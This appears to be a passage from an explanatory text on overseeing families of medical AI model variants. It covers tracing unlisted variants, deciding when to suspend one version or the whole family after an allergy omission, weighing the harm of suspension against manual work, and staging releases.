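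Variants without a known supplier are harder to reach. Bin Adil and Aamir cite an estimate that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face have no listed parent, so a warning that covers only registered descendants would miss many variants. Scanning public weights could find some of them, but not the copies that companies keep on private servers.

### Suspending one variant or the whole family

After the penicillin incident, the firm should stop using Cardiology 3 and run the saved record on the reference version, the base model and several other variants. Each needs repeated runs because answers vary. If a version omits the allergy 5% of the time, twenty runs have a 36% chance of missing the fault, and sixty have a 5% chance.

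| Result | Likely source | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Only Cardiology 3 fails | Its adapter or instructions | Withdraw it and review its descendants |
| Only versions with the same template fail | The template | Suspend those versions |
| The base model, the reference version and most variants fail | The base model | Suspend the family, and readmit versions that pass a new test |
| The scoring program had marked such omissions as correct | The test protocol | Rescore the saved answers of every version, and suspend those that no longer pass |
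| Nobody can find the cause, and the harm is severe | Unknown | Suspend the family for a short fixed period and investigate |

If the evidence points to the base model, the overseer should treat every variant as suspect, as the FDA did with the products that shared Sarepta's virus. It should not wait for a second variant to cause harm.

Suspending a widely used family can also hurt patients. Suppose the forty versions write 80,000 summaries a week and a fault harms one patient per 20,000 summaries, or four a week. If the family is suspended and doctors need ten minutes to write each summary by hand, they will spend more than 13,000 hours a week writing them. If their own omissions harm one patient per 10,000 summaries, that is eight patients a week instead of four. Before an emergency, the overseer needs an estimate of how safe the alternative is, and the approval should name a fallback,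 such as an older version without the fault. It may be enough to suspend only the riskiest uses, or to have a pharmacist check every allergy list until the firm repairs the model.

Staged release limits the damage before anyone has to make that choice. Suppose the firm moves the family to a new base model with a fault that affects one summary in 1,000. If every hospital switches at once, about 80 faulty summaries appear in the first week. If 5% of the work switches, about four appear, and there is still a 98% chance of at least one. Someone has to recognize a faulty summary when it appears, so reviewers should concentrate on the first group, and the release should pause until they finish. The rest of the work stays on the old version, so reviewers can compare summaries from the same week and hospitals can switch back.
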